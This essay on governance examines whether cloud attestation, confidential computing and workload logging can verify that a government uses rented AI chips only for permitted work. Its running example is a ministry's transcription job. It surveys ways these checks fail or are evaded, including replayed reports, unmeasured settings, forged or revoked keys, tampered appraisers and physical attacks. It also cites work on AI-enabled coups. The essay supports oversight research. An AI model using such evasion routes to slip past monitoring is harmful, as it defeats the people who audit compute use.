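# Cloud attestation and workload logging as checks on how governments use computing power

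## The question and the parties

Cloud attestation and workload logging are ways to find out what a computer in somebody else's data centre is doing. An attestation is a signed statement from a piece of hardware that identifies itself and the software it has loaded. A workload log records the jobs that ran on a group of machines, including when they ran, who owned them and how much computing power they used. Companies built both mainly for security and billing, but they might also help outsiders check how governments use computing power. Governments now rent computing power on a large scale under contracts and laws that forbid some uses, and outsiders mostly have to rely on a government's own assurance that it complies.

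Suppose that a ministry rents 1,000 AI chips for 30 days. Running day and night, they supply 1,000 × 30 × 24 = 720,000 chip-hours. The ministry may use them to transcribe recordings of calls to its own helpline, but not calls intercepted in bulk, meaning calls that an agency has collected without grounds to suspect the particular people speaking. The *permitted use* is what the contract, policy or law allows this customer to do with the machines, which here is transcribing the helpline calls.

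If someone doubted the ministry, it could produce an invoice for 720,000 chip-hours, but the invoice would not show what the chips did. A signed statement that the machines ran a speech-recognition program would be better evidence, though the same program would transcribe an intercepted call just as well. Listening to the recordings would come close to settling the matter. However, a stranger would then hear citizens talking to a ministry about their debts or their health, which is a small version of what the rule exists to prevent.

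### Why anyone would check a government

Mass surveillance is the most obvious worry. In the past, an agency that recorded a whole country's calls could never employ enough people to listen to them, but cheap transcription and search remove that limit. Journalists reported in 2025 that an Israeli military unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Surveillance has also been a point of dispute in the Pentagon's contracts with AI developers. Governments could also use the same rented chips to help choose targets for unlawful force.

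Another worry is that officials could use AI to seize power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that people who wanted to take over a state have historically needed many others to cooperate, and that AI systems able to do the work of soldiers and officials would weaken this check. Soldiers and officials also witness what a government does. If AI systems take over their work, a trustworthy record of what those systems did might replace a little of what these witnesses would have known.

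Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, that verification without adequate restraint could expose sensitive information and concentrate power in the hands of whoever runs the checks.

### Who wants to know, and who wants to hide

The *government customer* is the agency, ministry or military unit whose work runs on the machines. It wants to keep the contents of the calls private, and would have reason to even if it followed every rule. An intelligence agency would add that even a list of what it transcribes reveals whom it is watching. But a ministry that follows the rules can also benefit from a check, because without one it can't distinguish itself from a ministry that breaks them. Even the minister may know no more than an outsider about what a particular unit runs.

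The *provider* owns or operates the data centre. It wants payment, secure machines and no part in a scandal. Some providers may also prefer not to know very much, because knowledge creates pressure to act against a large customer. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, a study of how such companies could help to regulate AI developers, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) note that providers already hold billing information and can get basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. They think a provider could probably use this information to tell whether a large job trains a model or uses one to answer requests, and how much computing it took. The provider could not learn finer details, such as what kind of data went into training, without looking directly at the customer's code and data. The ministry's provider would therefore see, at best, that an existing model had run steadily for a month,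 but not whose voices were on the recordings.

The *developer* made the AI model, here a speech-recognition model, and may also be the provider. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between the company that supplies the model and decides the service's policies and the company that manages the machines, network and storage, though one company may do both. A developer wants to know whether customers break its usage policy and to stop anyone from copying the model. If the ministry downloaded an openly published model, the developer may never find out.

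Neither the ministry nor the provider it pays is a convincing judge of the ministry's conduct, so a third party, the *auditor*, has to examine it. The auditor might be a court, a parliamentary committee, an inspector, a data protection authority or a firm that one of these hires. It wants evidence that doesn't rest on the word of the ministry or the provider. It will also learn secrets, and the ministry will ask how it keeps them.

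The auditor's position is more awkward here than in most writing on AI regulation. In Heim and colleagues' scheme, the cloud provider stands between a private AI company and a government regulator, and can give the regulator evidence of a violation. If a ministry replaces the company, the regulator belongs to the same state as the suspect. Courts and inspectors do find against ministries, so the scheme can still work, but one can no longer assume the regulator is independent.

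The people whose data the ministry processes have not signed any agreement. Helpline callers want the ministry to handle their calls without anyone else hearing them, so a check that involves reading transcripts harms them even when the ministry is innocent. The people on intercepted calls would gain most from a check but are least able to ask for one, because they don't know the recordings exist.

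Researchers often reduce these parties to two roles. Baker and colleagues call them the "Prover", a private institution or government that tries to show it complies, and the "Verifier", which may be a government body or a third party. Attestation engineers use *verifier* more narrowly, for the party or service that checks an attestation against known-good values. The *relying party* is whoever acts on the result, for instance by releasing a decryption key. An auditor could be the verifier in this narrower sense, the relying party, or both.

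### Hashes, signatures and encryption in use

A *hash* is a short fingerprint of a file. The US standards agency, NIST, publishes the usual methods for computing hashes in its *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012). One of them, SHA-256, turns a file of almost any length into 256 bits. Changing the file will almost certainly change the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct two different files with the same hash. An auditor who knows the hash of an approved transcription program can therefore recognise an exact copy and detect a change to even one character. The hash doesn't reveal the file's contents unless there are few enough possibilities to try them all, as with phone numbers. A *measurement* is a hash of software or configuration that a machine takes before running it.

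A *digital signature* ties data to the holder of a key. Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the signer keeps a private key secret, and anyone may have the matching public key. Only the private key can produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check it. The recipient can also show the signed data to a third party as evidence of who signed it, which is important for an auditor who wasn't present at the signing. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly these bits, but not that the data is true. NIST cautions that the scheme depends on keeping the private key secret.

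*Encryption in use* protects data while a processor is working on it. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group founded to promote the technique, distinguishes three states of data in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022): in transit across a network, at rest in storage, and in use by a processor. Encryption in transit and at rest is routine, but an ordinary server holds data unencrypted in memory while the processor uses it, and an administrator with enough access could copy it. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes a remedy in which a memory encryption engine encrypts data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it. The part of the processor that isolates and encrypts code and data in this way is called a *trusted execution environment*, or TEE.

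The name slightly overstates the protection, since the processor still works on readable data inside the TEE. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on data without decrypting it, but the Confidential Computing Consortium rates its speed as low, compared with medium to high for a typical TEE. For a job like transcribing a month of calls, that difference is likely to determine which one is used.

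### A protection for customers, turned around

*Confidential computing* means running workloads inside TEEs so that the provider cannot read them. Its origin explains much of what it can and can't do for an auditor. In *Confidential computing*, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) links its growing importance to organisations that moved their processing out of their own data centres and so lost direct control of their data. The Confidential Computing Consortium lists system administrators, service providers and the infrastructure's owner among those a TEE may have to keep out. Microsoft tells Azure customers that it cannot access their unencrypted data when the feature is switched on and properly configured.

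The customer, here the ministry, has doubts about the provider, so all the evidence goes to the customer. Before the ministry sends any recordings, it asks the provider's machine for an attestation, checks it, and uploads the data only if the result is satisfactory.

Checking permitted use reverses these roles, because the ministry is now under suspicion and has to produce evidence for the provider, an auditor or the public. But the encryption still prevents the provider, which is best placed to notice misuse, from seeing the workload. A ministry that transcribed intercepted calls inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) would get the same protection that a hospital gets for its patient records.

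Commercial AI services already have a mild form of this problem. Shiina and colleagues observe that when a service confines everything derived from a user's prompts, the company has difficulty monitoring safety or diagnosing failures. Their proposal assumes that a company will avoid misconduct its users could detect, because it would lose their trust if exposed. That assumption seems fair for a firm with competitors, but it is much weaker for a government, which may be able to classify the evidence and whose citizens can't switch to another provider.

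Attestation can also be used, to some extent, to check customers, since an auditor can verify a signature just as a customer can. Heim and colleagues suggested in 2024 that, after more research, confidential computing might let customers prove detailed facts about a workload without otherwise revealing sensitive data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of such mechanisms, still classes the use of trusted execution environments (TEEs) to attest workloads on AI chips as needing research and development before it is good enough for governance.

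Changing the direction of the check also changes the incentives, which is part of the difficulty. A customer protecting its own data wants the check to work and will set it up carefully, while a ministry with something to hide wants a check that only appears to work. The adversary may also be stronger, because the customer here is a nation state, which in the original use is just one of many possible attackers. The Confidential Computing Consortium aims to make attacks on a TEE not "economically or logically viable", but concedes that nation states may weigh those costs differently from other attackers.

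### Preventing, detecting and proving

People who ask for "verification" of the ministry's promise may want different things, and a tool that provides one can be useless for another.

*Prevention* means the prohibited job doesn't run, or doesn't get what it needs to run. A provider might refuse to start unapproved software or might suspend the account. Baker and colleagues discuss tamper-proof hardware that would both check for violations and block them. They advise caution with such tools, for example by requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. The ministry's case shows the risk, since whoever can stop the forbidden transcription can probably stop the helpline as well.

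*Detection* means that somebody notices a violation, during it or afterwards. Imperfect detection is still useful, since a fair chance of exposure may deter an official who has a career to lose. Detecting a violation doesn't settle how to respond to it. Baker and colleagues treat penalties as a separate step and point to nuclear inspection, where the International Atomic Energy Agency looks for violations and mainly leaves it to states to act on them. The weakness of detection is that finding no violation may mean either that the ministry complied or that the monitoring was poor.

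*Proof* that no violation happened is much harder to provide, because no one can sign a record of an event that never took place, and the person to convince may trust neither the ministry nor the provider. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a way to provide such proof by collecting signed receipts for everything the chips did and showing that the receipts leave no room for anything else. In one of its examples, an operator of many chips runs only scientific or other simulations and combines a month's receipts into a single statement that the chips did no AI work that month.

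The ministry would need receipts for all 720,000 chip-hours, including idle time, and each would have to link the work to helpline recordings. If the receipts covered only 700,000, the missing 20,000 would be under 3 per cent of the total, but that is equivalent to nearly 28 chips running continuously for a month, and the other receipts would not show what those chips were doing. Even a complete set would cover only the chips in question, and the ministry could have taken the intercepted calls to another data centre.

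Researchers have mostly worked on parts of this chain. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a design for recording the traffic in and out of a group of AI machines, and concentrates on evidence that the inspected party cannot tamper with. It expressly leaves aside which workloads a rule should allow and whether the declared workloads comply with it, though the ministry's dispute is entirely about compliance.

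The ministry's project is also smaller than those Baker and colleagues write about. They discuss rules for the largest AI projects, which they define as using thousands of high-end chips for several months, and the ministry's use of 1,000 chips for 30 days is below that threshold. They expect power meters and similar sensors to work poorly for small deployments, which could fall within the margin of error. They think built-in chip features and devices that intercept network traffic might do better, because these could in principle expose all of the code and data that pass between chips. A ministry, and the people calling its helpline, would have more reason to resist this kind of access than any other.

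## How attestation shows which machine and software are running

Suppose the ministry's 1,000 chips are in 125 servers, with eight chips in each. On each server, the ministry starts a *virtual machine*, a software computer that runs on a physical computer's processor and memory, and installs its transcription program there. Nobody at the ministry has seen the servers, so it has to rely on attestation to learn what each virtual machine has loaded.

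The usual terms for attestation come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) calls the machine being checked the *Attester*. It produces *Evidence*, a set of claims about its own hardware, software and settings. The *Verifier* compares the Evidence with *reference values*, the known-good measurements, and issues an *Attestation Result* for the *Relying Party*. An *Endorser*, usually the manufacturer, vouches for the hardware's ability to measure and sign, and a *Reference Value Provider* supplies the reference values.

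The document, RFC 9334, allows one organisation to hold several roles, so an auditor should check who holds each one. If the ministry writes the transcription program and also supplies the reference values, a match only shows that the ministry is running what it said it would run, and someone else still has to read the program to check what it does.

### Isolating a virtual machine

On an ordinary cloud server, a program called a hypervisor creates the virtual machines, shares the hardware among them, and can read their memory. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP are processor features that stop it from reading that memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains that, with TDX, the processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor and the server's operating system never hold,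 and detects attempts to corrupt that memory or put old contents back. The hypervisor still starts the virtual machine and gives it processor time, so the provider can switch it off.

TDX and SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, whereas Intel's older SGX protects a single program. The ministry can therefore move existing software into the protected area with few changes. But the protected area then also contains the operating system and its drivers, any of which might be able to read the recordings. An attestation that covered only the transcription program would leave most of this code unexamined.

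### From the key in the chip to the signed report

CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a security company's test on Google Cloud, describes a TDX attestation step by step. The process starts in the factory, where Intel sets two secret keys in fuses on each processor. Intel keeps a copy of one in its own secure hardware. The other is unique to the chip, and nobody stores a copy elsewhere. The processor uses this second key to derive an *attestation key*, which it uses to sign the Evidence.

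A verifier has no reason to trust a signature from an unknown key, so Intel provides a chain of certificates. Its root key certifies an intermediate key, which certifies a key specific to the processor, which certifies the attestation key. A verifier that has Intel's public root key can follow the chain down to the individual machine. In the IETF's terms, these certificates are Intel's endorsement.

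The next step is measured start-up, in which each piece of software measures the one after it before handing over control. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of start-up code in read-only memory that measures a bootloader, which then measures the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel can then measure an application. Nothing measures the first code that runs, so the designer has to make it very hard to alter.

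The processor keeps the measurements in special registers. Software can't write whatever it likes there. It can only extend a register, according to this rule:

new register = H(old register || H(component))

H is a hash function, and || means joining two strings end to end. Suppose that a register starts at zero and the ministry's machine loads a kernel, then the transcription program, then a settings file. The register takes these values in turn:

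R₁ = H(0 || H(kernel))

R₂ = H(R₁ || H(program))

R₃ = H(R₂ || H(settings))

R₃ depends on all three files and their order. A malicious program that loads later can add more measurements, but it can't remove its own, because it would have to find an input that hashes back to the earlier value. Only a restart clears the register. The machine can also keep an event log, which lists everything it measured. A verifier can run the log's entries through the formula and check whether the result matches the register's value. If someone has tampered with the log, the two values will differ.

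TDX has one register for the virtual machine's initial contents, typically its firmware (the low-level code that starts it up). It has four more registers that software can extend during and after start-up.

A signed report could still be an old one. The ministry might start the approved software on Monday, save the report, and send it after loading something else on Tuesday. To prevent this, the verifier sends a *nonce*, a random number it has not used before, and the machine has to include it in the report. A TDX report has 64 bytes for such data. The nonce shows that the machine produced the report after the verifier chose the number, though the registers may describe a start-up that happened weeks earlier.

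At the virtual machine's request, the processor now produces a report containing the register values and the nonce. This report is valid only within the same server, so a separate protected program from Intel, the quoting enclave, turns it into a *quote*, which is the Evidence. The enclave signs the quote with the attestation key and sends it out with the certificates.

### Comparing the measurements and passing on the result

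The verifier checks the certificates, the signature and the nonce, and then compares the measurements with the reference values. This comparison takes the most preparation, because somebody has to work out the reference values in advance.

CENSUS tried this with a standard version of Linux. It built the start-up image itself, calculated the expected values and compared them with those in the live quote. One of the extendable registers matched. CENSUS did not calculate another in advance, because events during start-up make its value harder to reproduce. It also reproduced the firmware measurement with a tool from Google. Part of the firmware's source code remained closed, so an auditor in the same position could confirm that the firmware was Google's but could not read all of what it does.

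Reproducible builds partly solve this by letting customers check reference values that they would otherwise have to take on trust from the supplier. In *Remote Attestation*, the documentation for its encrypted AI service, the developer Cohere promises customers open source code that they can compile themselves to obtain the published measurements.

The result can reach the Relying Party by two routes. In the *passport* flow, the Attester sends its Evidence to the Verifier, receives a signed result and shows it to any Relying Party that asks. In the *background check* flow, the Attester gives its Evidence to the Relying Party, which passes it to a Verifier and gets the result back. Cohere uses both. On Intel processors, Intel's verification service issues a token that is valid for a few minutes. On AMD processors, a program on the customer's premises sends the nonce and checks the processor's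 Evidence itself, so it acts as both Verifier and Relying Party.

The background check seems better for an auditor who doubts the ministry, because the auditor chooses the moment, the nonce and the Verifier. With a passport, the ministry decides when to obtain a result and whom to show it to, although a short expiry time limits how much it can gain from this. The ministry may still prefer the passport because, as Birkholz and colleagues note, a background check may reveal sensitive system details in the Evidence to the Relying Party. The passport flow also fails if the Attester can't reach the Verifier, which is a problem for a system with no outside connection.

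A relying party that receives a token must still check it. CENSUS lists verifying the token's signature, matching the nonce and reading the individual claims, including one that shows whether someone could attach a debugger to the virtual machine. Even a genuine processor running the right software would offer the recordings little protection in debug mode.

### Joining the AI chips to the processor

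Most of the ministry's work happens on the AI chips, which a processor's attestation doesn't cover by itself. NVIDIA's Hopper generation was the first family of graphics chips with a trusted execution environment, according to *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024). Using confidential mode on an H100, the main Hopper chip, still requires a processor with TDX or SEV-SNP, according to *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025).

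*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of NVIDIA's system, describes how a virtual machine and an NVIDIA chip establish a protected connection. NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each chip's fuses, and the chip signs its own attestation report with a key from a hierarchy that starts in the silicon. When confidential mode is on, the NVIDIA driver inside the virtual machine negotiates a shared secret with the chip. The driver and the chip derive session keys from this secret to protect the data they exchange, so the hypervisor can't read the data even if it carries it.

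Intel (2026) describes a *composite attestation* that combines the two kinds of Evidence. Software in the virtual machine collects the TDX quote and a report from each AI chip. One request can cover up to eight chips from the Hopper generation or its successor, Blackwell. Intel's service checks the quote and forwards the chips' reports to NVIDIA's service, which compares them with its own reference values and returns a signed result. Intel's service checks that result and includes it in its own signed token. If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel issues no token. NVIDIA also offers a local verifier, which reduces the dependence on its service but still has to fetch reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA.

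The ministry would need at least 125 such requests to cover its 1,000 chips. Each involves quite a few signatures, and they cover different things:

| Who or what signs | What the signature covers |
|---|---|
| Intel, through its certificates | The key specific to this processor |
| The processor-specific key | The attestation key |
| The attestation key | The virtual machine's measurements and the 64 bytes that carry the nonce |
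| Each AI chip's attestation key | That chip's report, including its nonce |
| NVIDIA, as Reference Value Provider | The expected measurements of the AI chips' driver and firmware |
| The builder of the virtual machine's software | The expected measurements of that software, if the builder signs its releases as Cohere does |
| NVIDIA's verification service | The result for the AI chips |
| Intel's verification service | The result for the processor, with NVIDIA's result inside it |

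None of these signatures covers a recording or a transcript. In Intel's sample token, the AI chips' part of the result lists the chip's model, the driver and firmware versions, whether debugging is off, and whether the nonce and certificates passed their checks. No field identifies the AI model or program that the chip is running. That information has to come from the virtual machine's measurements, so the auditor would learn almost nothing about the ministry's work from an attestation of the AI chips alone.

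### Releasing a key only to approved software

With only the checks described so far, the ministry's machine could fail every one and keep working. Attestation-gated key release changes this by encrypting something the machine needs and giving the key only to approved software. NVIDIA's *Attestation* describes how this works for an encrypted AI model or container (a program packaged with the files it needs). Software inside the virtual machine collects evidence from the processor and the AI chips and sends it to a remote verifier, which releases the key if the evidence satisfies the policy.

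For the transcription service, an auditor might first read the source code, build the software independently and record the reference values. The developer encrypts the speech-recognition model, and the ministry's archive encrypts the helpline recordings. Both place their decryption keys on a key server that the ministry, or perhaps the auditor, runs outside the provider's data centre.

When the virtual machine starts, it measures its software and generates a fresh pair of keys. The private key stays in protected memory. The virtual machine puts a hash of the public key and the nonce into the 64-byte field, so the attestation key's signature covers both. The key server checks the Evidence, including the AI chips' part, and then encrypts the two decryption keys so that only the virtual machine's private key can decrypt them. The provider can copy the encrypted keys from the network but can't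 use them. The virtual machine decrypts the model and the recordings and begins transcribing.

Now suppose someone edits the settings file so that the program also stores a voiceprint of each caller. At the next start-up, H(settings) changes, and so does R₃. R₁ and R₂ stay the same, and the event log shows that the settings file caused the mismatch. The key server withholds the keys because of the mismatch, without analysing what the edit does, so the machine can't decrypt the model or the recordings.

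The attestation check would also report a mismatch if the ministry had corrected a spelling mistake or installed an urgent security patch. Someone therefore has to approve new reference values for every update. If approval takes a week, the ministry has to run the unpatched version or stop transcribing during that time.

The edit has this effect only if the machine measures the settings file. If the program reads its settings from a disk after start-up and nothing hashes them, R₃ stays the same and the key server releases the keys. The program's author can prevent this by writing the file's expected hash into the measured program and making the program reject any other version. Changes to a running system need a separate defence. In NVIDIA's design, a component inside the virtual machine enforces a fixed policy on commands from outside, which stops a server administrator from opening a command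 line in the ministry's container after it has passed attestation. The key server cannot take back a key it has already released and can only refuse the next request.

Whether attestation constrains the ministry depends on who controls the keys. A key server that releases keys only to approved software protects the helpline recordings from the provider and from unapproved software. The ministry wouldn't need that server to open intercepted calls, because it would already have them in readable form. An auditor who wanted to restrain the ministry would need to control something it uses for both the helpline recordings and the intercepted calls, such as the speech-recognition model. Birkholz and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, in which a manufacturer gives an AI model only to devices that pass attestation, and the person it wants to keep out may be the device's own buyer. But controlling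 the model would do little to restrain the ministry if it can download a comparable one for free.

### What confidential mode costs

Confidential mode slows machines by an amount that depends heavily on the software, and a large slowdown would give a ministry a good excuse to refuse these checks. Asad and Grunseid tested a server with an Intel Xeon 6767P processor under TDX and eight NVIDIA B200 (Blackwell) chips, running the same language models from the same disks with confidential mode on and off. A well-configured large model lost about 1.5 per cent of its output speed on four chips and about 3 per cent on eight. A small model on one chip lost 34 to 39 per cent with serving software not adapted for confidential mode. With adapted software, another model on one chip usually lost about 1 per cent or less, and 6.5 per cent at worst. Training on eight chips was 10 to 13 per cent slower.

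The chips calculate as fast as before. The delay comes from communication, because each batch of instructions from the processor takes about 12 microseconds longer and encryption slows the traffic between chips. The unadapted software also waited for an encrypted copy to finish at every step, which left the chip idle. Both researchers work at Confidential.ai, which probably has an interest in low figures, but they report the high ones too.

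Results for the older H100 vary too. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports tests on a virtual machine with one H100, rented from Google Cloud. Confidential mode cut the total output of the language model Mistral-7B by 15 per cent and that of the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B by 17.5 per cent. (The paper gives 17.7 and 21.1 per cent because it divides the gap by the slower speed.) The first piece of an answer took 22 to 28 per cent longer to arrive. The team had switched off Secure Boot, a check on start-up software, and does not present its set-up as fully secure. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) reports a loss of only 4 to 8 per cent on H100s, which shrank as the team processed more requests together and used longer inputs.

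All of these tests used language models, so the loss of computing time for speech recognition is a guess. A speech-recognition model normally fits on one chip, so the single-chip results are the closest comparison. A 1 per cent loss would be 7,200 of the 720,000 chip-hours the ministry paid for, and a 39 per cent loss would be 280,800. An auditor would want to know which figure was right before estimating how many calls the machines should have been able to transcribe. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long attestation and starting a confidential virtual machine take, but that time probably matters little for a job that runs for a month.

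### What is on sale and what a regulator would still need

Parts of this system are ordinary commercial products in 2026. Google rents confidential virtual machines with H100s, and Intel and NVIDIA run verification services. Cohere sells a model service in which the customer's software checks the processor and AI chips before sending a request. Each response comes with an attestation certificate.

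*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined documentation from four of the largest AI services, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock, as of May 2026. None of them let customers attest the ordinary model service, although Google and Amazon sell the underlying technology separately. Ansari expects that the services could add attestation within two or three years and thinks product decisions are holding it back more than missing technology. The sample did not include Cohere.

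The same author's earlier survey, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, is less optimistic about attestation for regulators. One of its reasons, that confidential computing on AI chips is limited to a single chip, is out of date. Intel's service now attests eight chips together, and Asad and Grunseid ran models across eight. Scale is still a problem for large training runs, which spread one job over hundreds or thousands of chips in many servers. Asad and Grunseid expect confidential mode to make communication between servers harder, though they did not measure it. This is less of a problem for the ministry, because its 125 servers can transcribe different calls without exchanging any data.

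A hostile state is a bigger problem than scale, especially if it has physical access to the machines. Ansari rates twenty ways of governing deployed AI models and finds none of them adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. These are one researcher's judgements. A second rater who looked at seven of the twenty readiness ratings agreed exactly on five and differed by one step on the other two.

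Regulators may also want proof of what happened during a job, but the products on sale mostly attest what a machine loaded before the job began. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists possibilities such as proof that a developer ran a particular safety test or kept a prohibited dataset out of training.

### The claim that a valid attestation supports

If every check succeeds on one of the ministry's servers, the auditor can claim that a genuine Intel processor produced the report after the verifier issued its nonce. The report describes a virtual machine that had loaded firmware, a kernel, a transcription program and settings whose hashes match the approved ones. The auditor can also claim that debugging was off and that the virtual machine was using up to eight genuine NVIDIA chips in confidential mode, with approved firmware and drivers. If the approved software generates its keys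 as designed, the private key that matches the public key in the report exists only inside that virtual machine. All of this assumes that the manufacturers, their hardware and the verifiers deserve trust. The checks don't show what data the ministry then gives the program, which could include intercepted calls.

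## What an attestation asks you to trust

An auditor who accepts an attestation from the ministry's servers has to trust several organisations. Intel issued the keys, somebody chose the expected hashes, the provider installed the firmware, and somebody runs the service that compares the results. Any of them could carelessly or deliberately make a valid report misleading, and in some cases nobody outside would notice.

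### The chip maker's keys

An auditor can rely on Intel's signature only if Intel certifies nothing but genuine processors and each processor keeps its attestation key secret. If Intel certified a key that belongs to no processor, whoever held that key could sign a report for any software they liked, and the report would pass all of the auditor's checks. A rogue employee might certify such a key, or a government might order Intel to do so. Someone inside Intel might notice the unexplained certificate, and so might an auditor who compared the certificates with an inventory of the machines in the building.

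A state could also interfere before the chips leave the factory. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats this as a more serious threat than attacks on individual chips, because a backdoor inserted during design, manufacture or packaging would affect a whole production run. Ruiloba Portilla (2025) points out in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* that nobody can patch a flaw in the hardware itself after manufacture.

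The auditor may have to trust a chip maker's online service as well as its chips. In *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026) distinguish evidence that an auditor can check directly against the chip maker's public root key from evidence that passes through a service run by the cloud provider or the chip maker. The combined Intel and NVIDIA result for the ministry's servers passes through services at both companies. The framework, a draft from the US non-profit MITRE and two companies, would require each piece of evidence to be labelled with its route. The helpline's callers did not choose the provider, and Spina, Warner and colleagues expect people in that position to accept only the direct route.

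An attestation is easier to trust if the chip maker and the cloud provider are different companies, since they would have to collude to deceive the auditor. But cloud providers increasingly make their own chips, according to *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) by the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that writes standards for secure hardware.

### The source of the expected hashes

A match shows that the machine loaded approved software, but the approval may not mean much. The Trusted Computing Group argues that a hash is meaningful only when it's tied to something real, such as an audit or public code. One respected auditor could examine a vendor's software on behalf of all its customers. The vendor could also publish the exact programs it deploys and record them in a *transparency log*, a public list from which nobody can remove an entry without leaving evidence. The log stops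 an operator from hiding a malicious version after deploying it, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone has read the code.

Reproducible builds catch a contractor who ships a program that differs from the published source code, but not one who puts the unwanted function in the source. The hashes would then match, and only someone who read the code carefully would notice the function. An intelligence agency is unlikely to publish its source code, so the only readers may be a few people with security clearances, some of whom may work for the government they are checking.

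It also matters who can add a hash to the approved list. Spina and colleagues propose two sets of reference values, one set by the platform's vendor and the other by the customer. The vendor's values cover the kernel, the operating system and the monitoring programs, and the customer can't override them. They designed this to stop a dishonest insider at the customer from approving an altered kernel, and it would also stop the ministry itself. The ministry would still choose the values for its own transcription program, unless the auditor had to countersign them.

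### Outdated firmware and withdrawn keys

The provider usually installs the firmware underneath the ministry's virtual machines. If the provider leaves a known flaw unpatched, the server may still produce a correctly signed report, and the Trusted Computing Group warns that some flaws could cause a device to misreport its state. Verifiers usually guard against this by rejecting firmware older than a set minimum version, which should catch an outdated server if the verifier's operator keeps that minimum up to date.

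Choosing the minimum firmware version is difficult. In December 2025, AMD released firmware updates after researchers reported that someone with physical access might be able to run their own code on a chip's security processor. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes the updates as an extra layer of defence against an attack outside the product's threat model. An auditor who raised the minimum the next day would have locked out every server still waiting for the update, while waiting a month would have meant accepting reports from machines with a publicly known flaw. A ministry could always give operational reasons for waiting.

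Anyone who extracts a chip's private key can forge its attestations, so the chip maker has to revoke the matching certificate. It can do this only after learning of the theft, and the verifier then needs the current list of revoked certificates. In a disconnected data centre, that list is only as recent as the last delivery.

### Software that changes after start-up

A check made only at start-up wouldn't reveal a program that a ministry administrator or an intruder started later. *Continuous attestation*, the subject of the MITRE draft, repeats the check while the job runs.

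Spina and colleagues divide the evidence into three layers. The platform layer covers the hardware and firmware, and the image layer covers the software that the machine loaded. Most existing attestation covers only these two. The runtime layer adds what has happened since loading, including whether the kernel has changed, which new programs have started and which outside addresses they have contacted. The recommended interval for runtime checks is 60 seconds. At that rate, each of the ministry's 125 servers would go through 43,200 checks over the 30 days, for a total of 5.4 million verdicts.

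The appraiser, the program that compares the evidence with the reference values, runs inside the protected area or right next to it, and only its signed verdict leaves. This is partly because checking a kernel may involve gigabytes of memory and partly because the raw evidence is sensitive. The arrangement suits the ministry, but it makes the auditor rely on a program running beside the ministry's own. Spina and colleagues acknowledge that a tampered appraiser could sign false passes, and they recommend measuring its settings too.

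Another component, the publisher, sends the verdicts to the relying party and might try to hide a failure. It can't forge the signed evidence, because it doesn't have the keys. It can't stop sending verdicts either, because a relying party that receives nothing for a set time should treat the machine as untrusted. The draft also puts verdicts in a public transparency log, where a discrepancy would expose the publisher. An intelligence agency would probably object to a public record of when its machines run, so its auditor might have to keep the log privately.

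A failed check must have consequences, so the machine should have to renew its access regularly instead of receiving a key once. Spina and colleagues suggest that the credentials a machine uses to identify itself to other services should expire after two or three intervals at most. If the ministry's archive required such credentials, a server that failed a check would lose access to the recordings within about three minutes.

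False alarms could undermine this. The Trusted Computing Group worries that unreliable attestation could cause expensive machines to be rejected even though they work. A ministry could also tell an auditor that a real violation was a bug. If one verdict in 100,000 were a false failure, the ministry's servers would produce 54 false failures in the month.

The runtime checks also miss a lot. They compare a program's behaviour with a profile of what is normal, so they don't catch an attacker who stays within it. They don't examine the content of permitted connections. Programs in languages such as Python, which AI developers use heavily, can load code while running, and the file measurements may not capture it. The monitoring covers the main processor much better than the AI chips, for which the industry has no standard behavioural data yet. The application's operator writes the profile, so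 here the ministry would define what counts as normal unless someone else had to approve it.

### Whoever holds the machine

Attestation is weakest when the party being checked has physical access to the server. Academic researchers with such access have defeated it, and Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* describes risks to Intel, AMD and NVIDIA trusted execution environments.

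AMD and Intel don't claim to protect against this kind of physical attack. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations for one such finding, because physical attacks are outside SEV-SNP's scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on the same research. Intel also acknowledges that earlier attacks of this kind could reach the attestation keys of SGX, its older technology. The MITRE draft also excludes physical attacks and leaves them to the cloud provider's site security.

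(The exclusions go beyond physical attacks. AMD's *SNPeek* puts known *side channels*, which let an observer infer secrets from signs such as timing, outside the threat model too, although newer processors have some defences. These mainly threaten the privacy of the helpline calls.)

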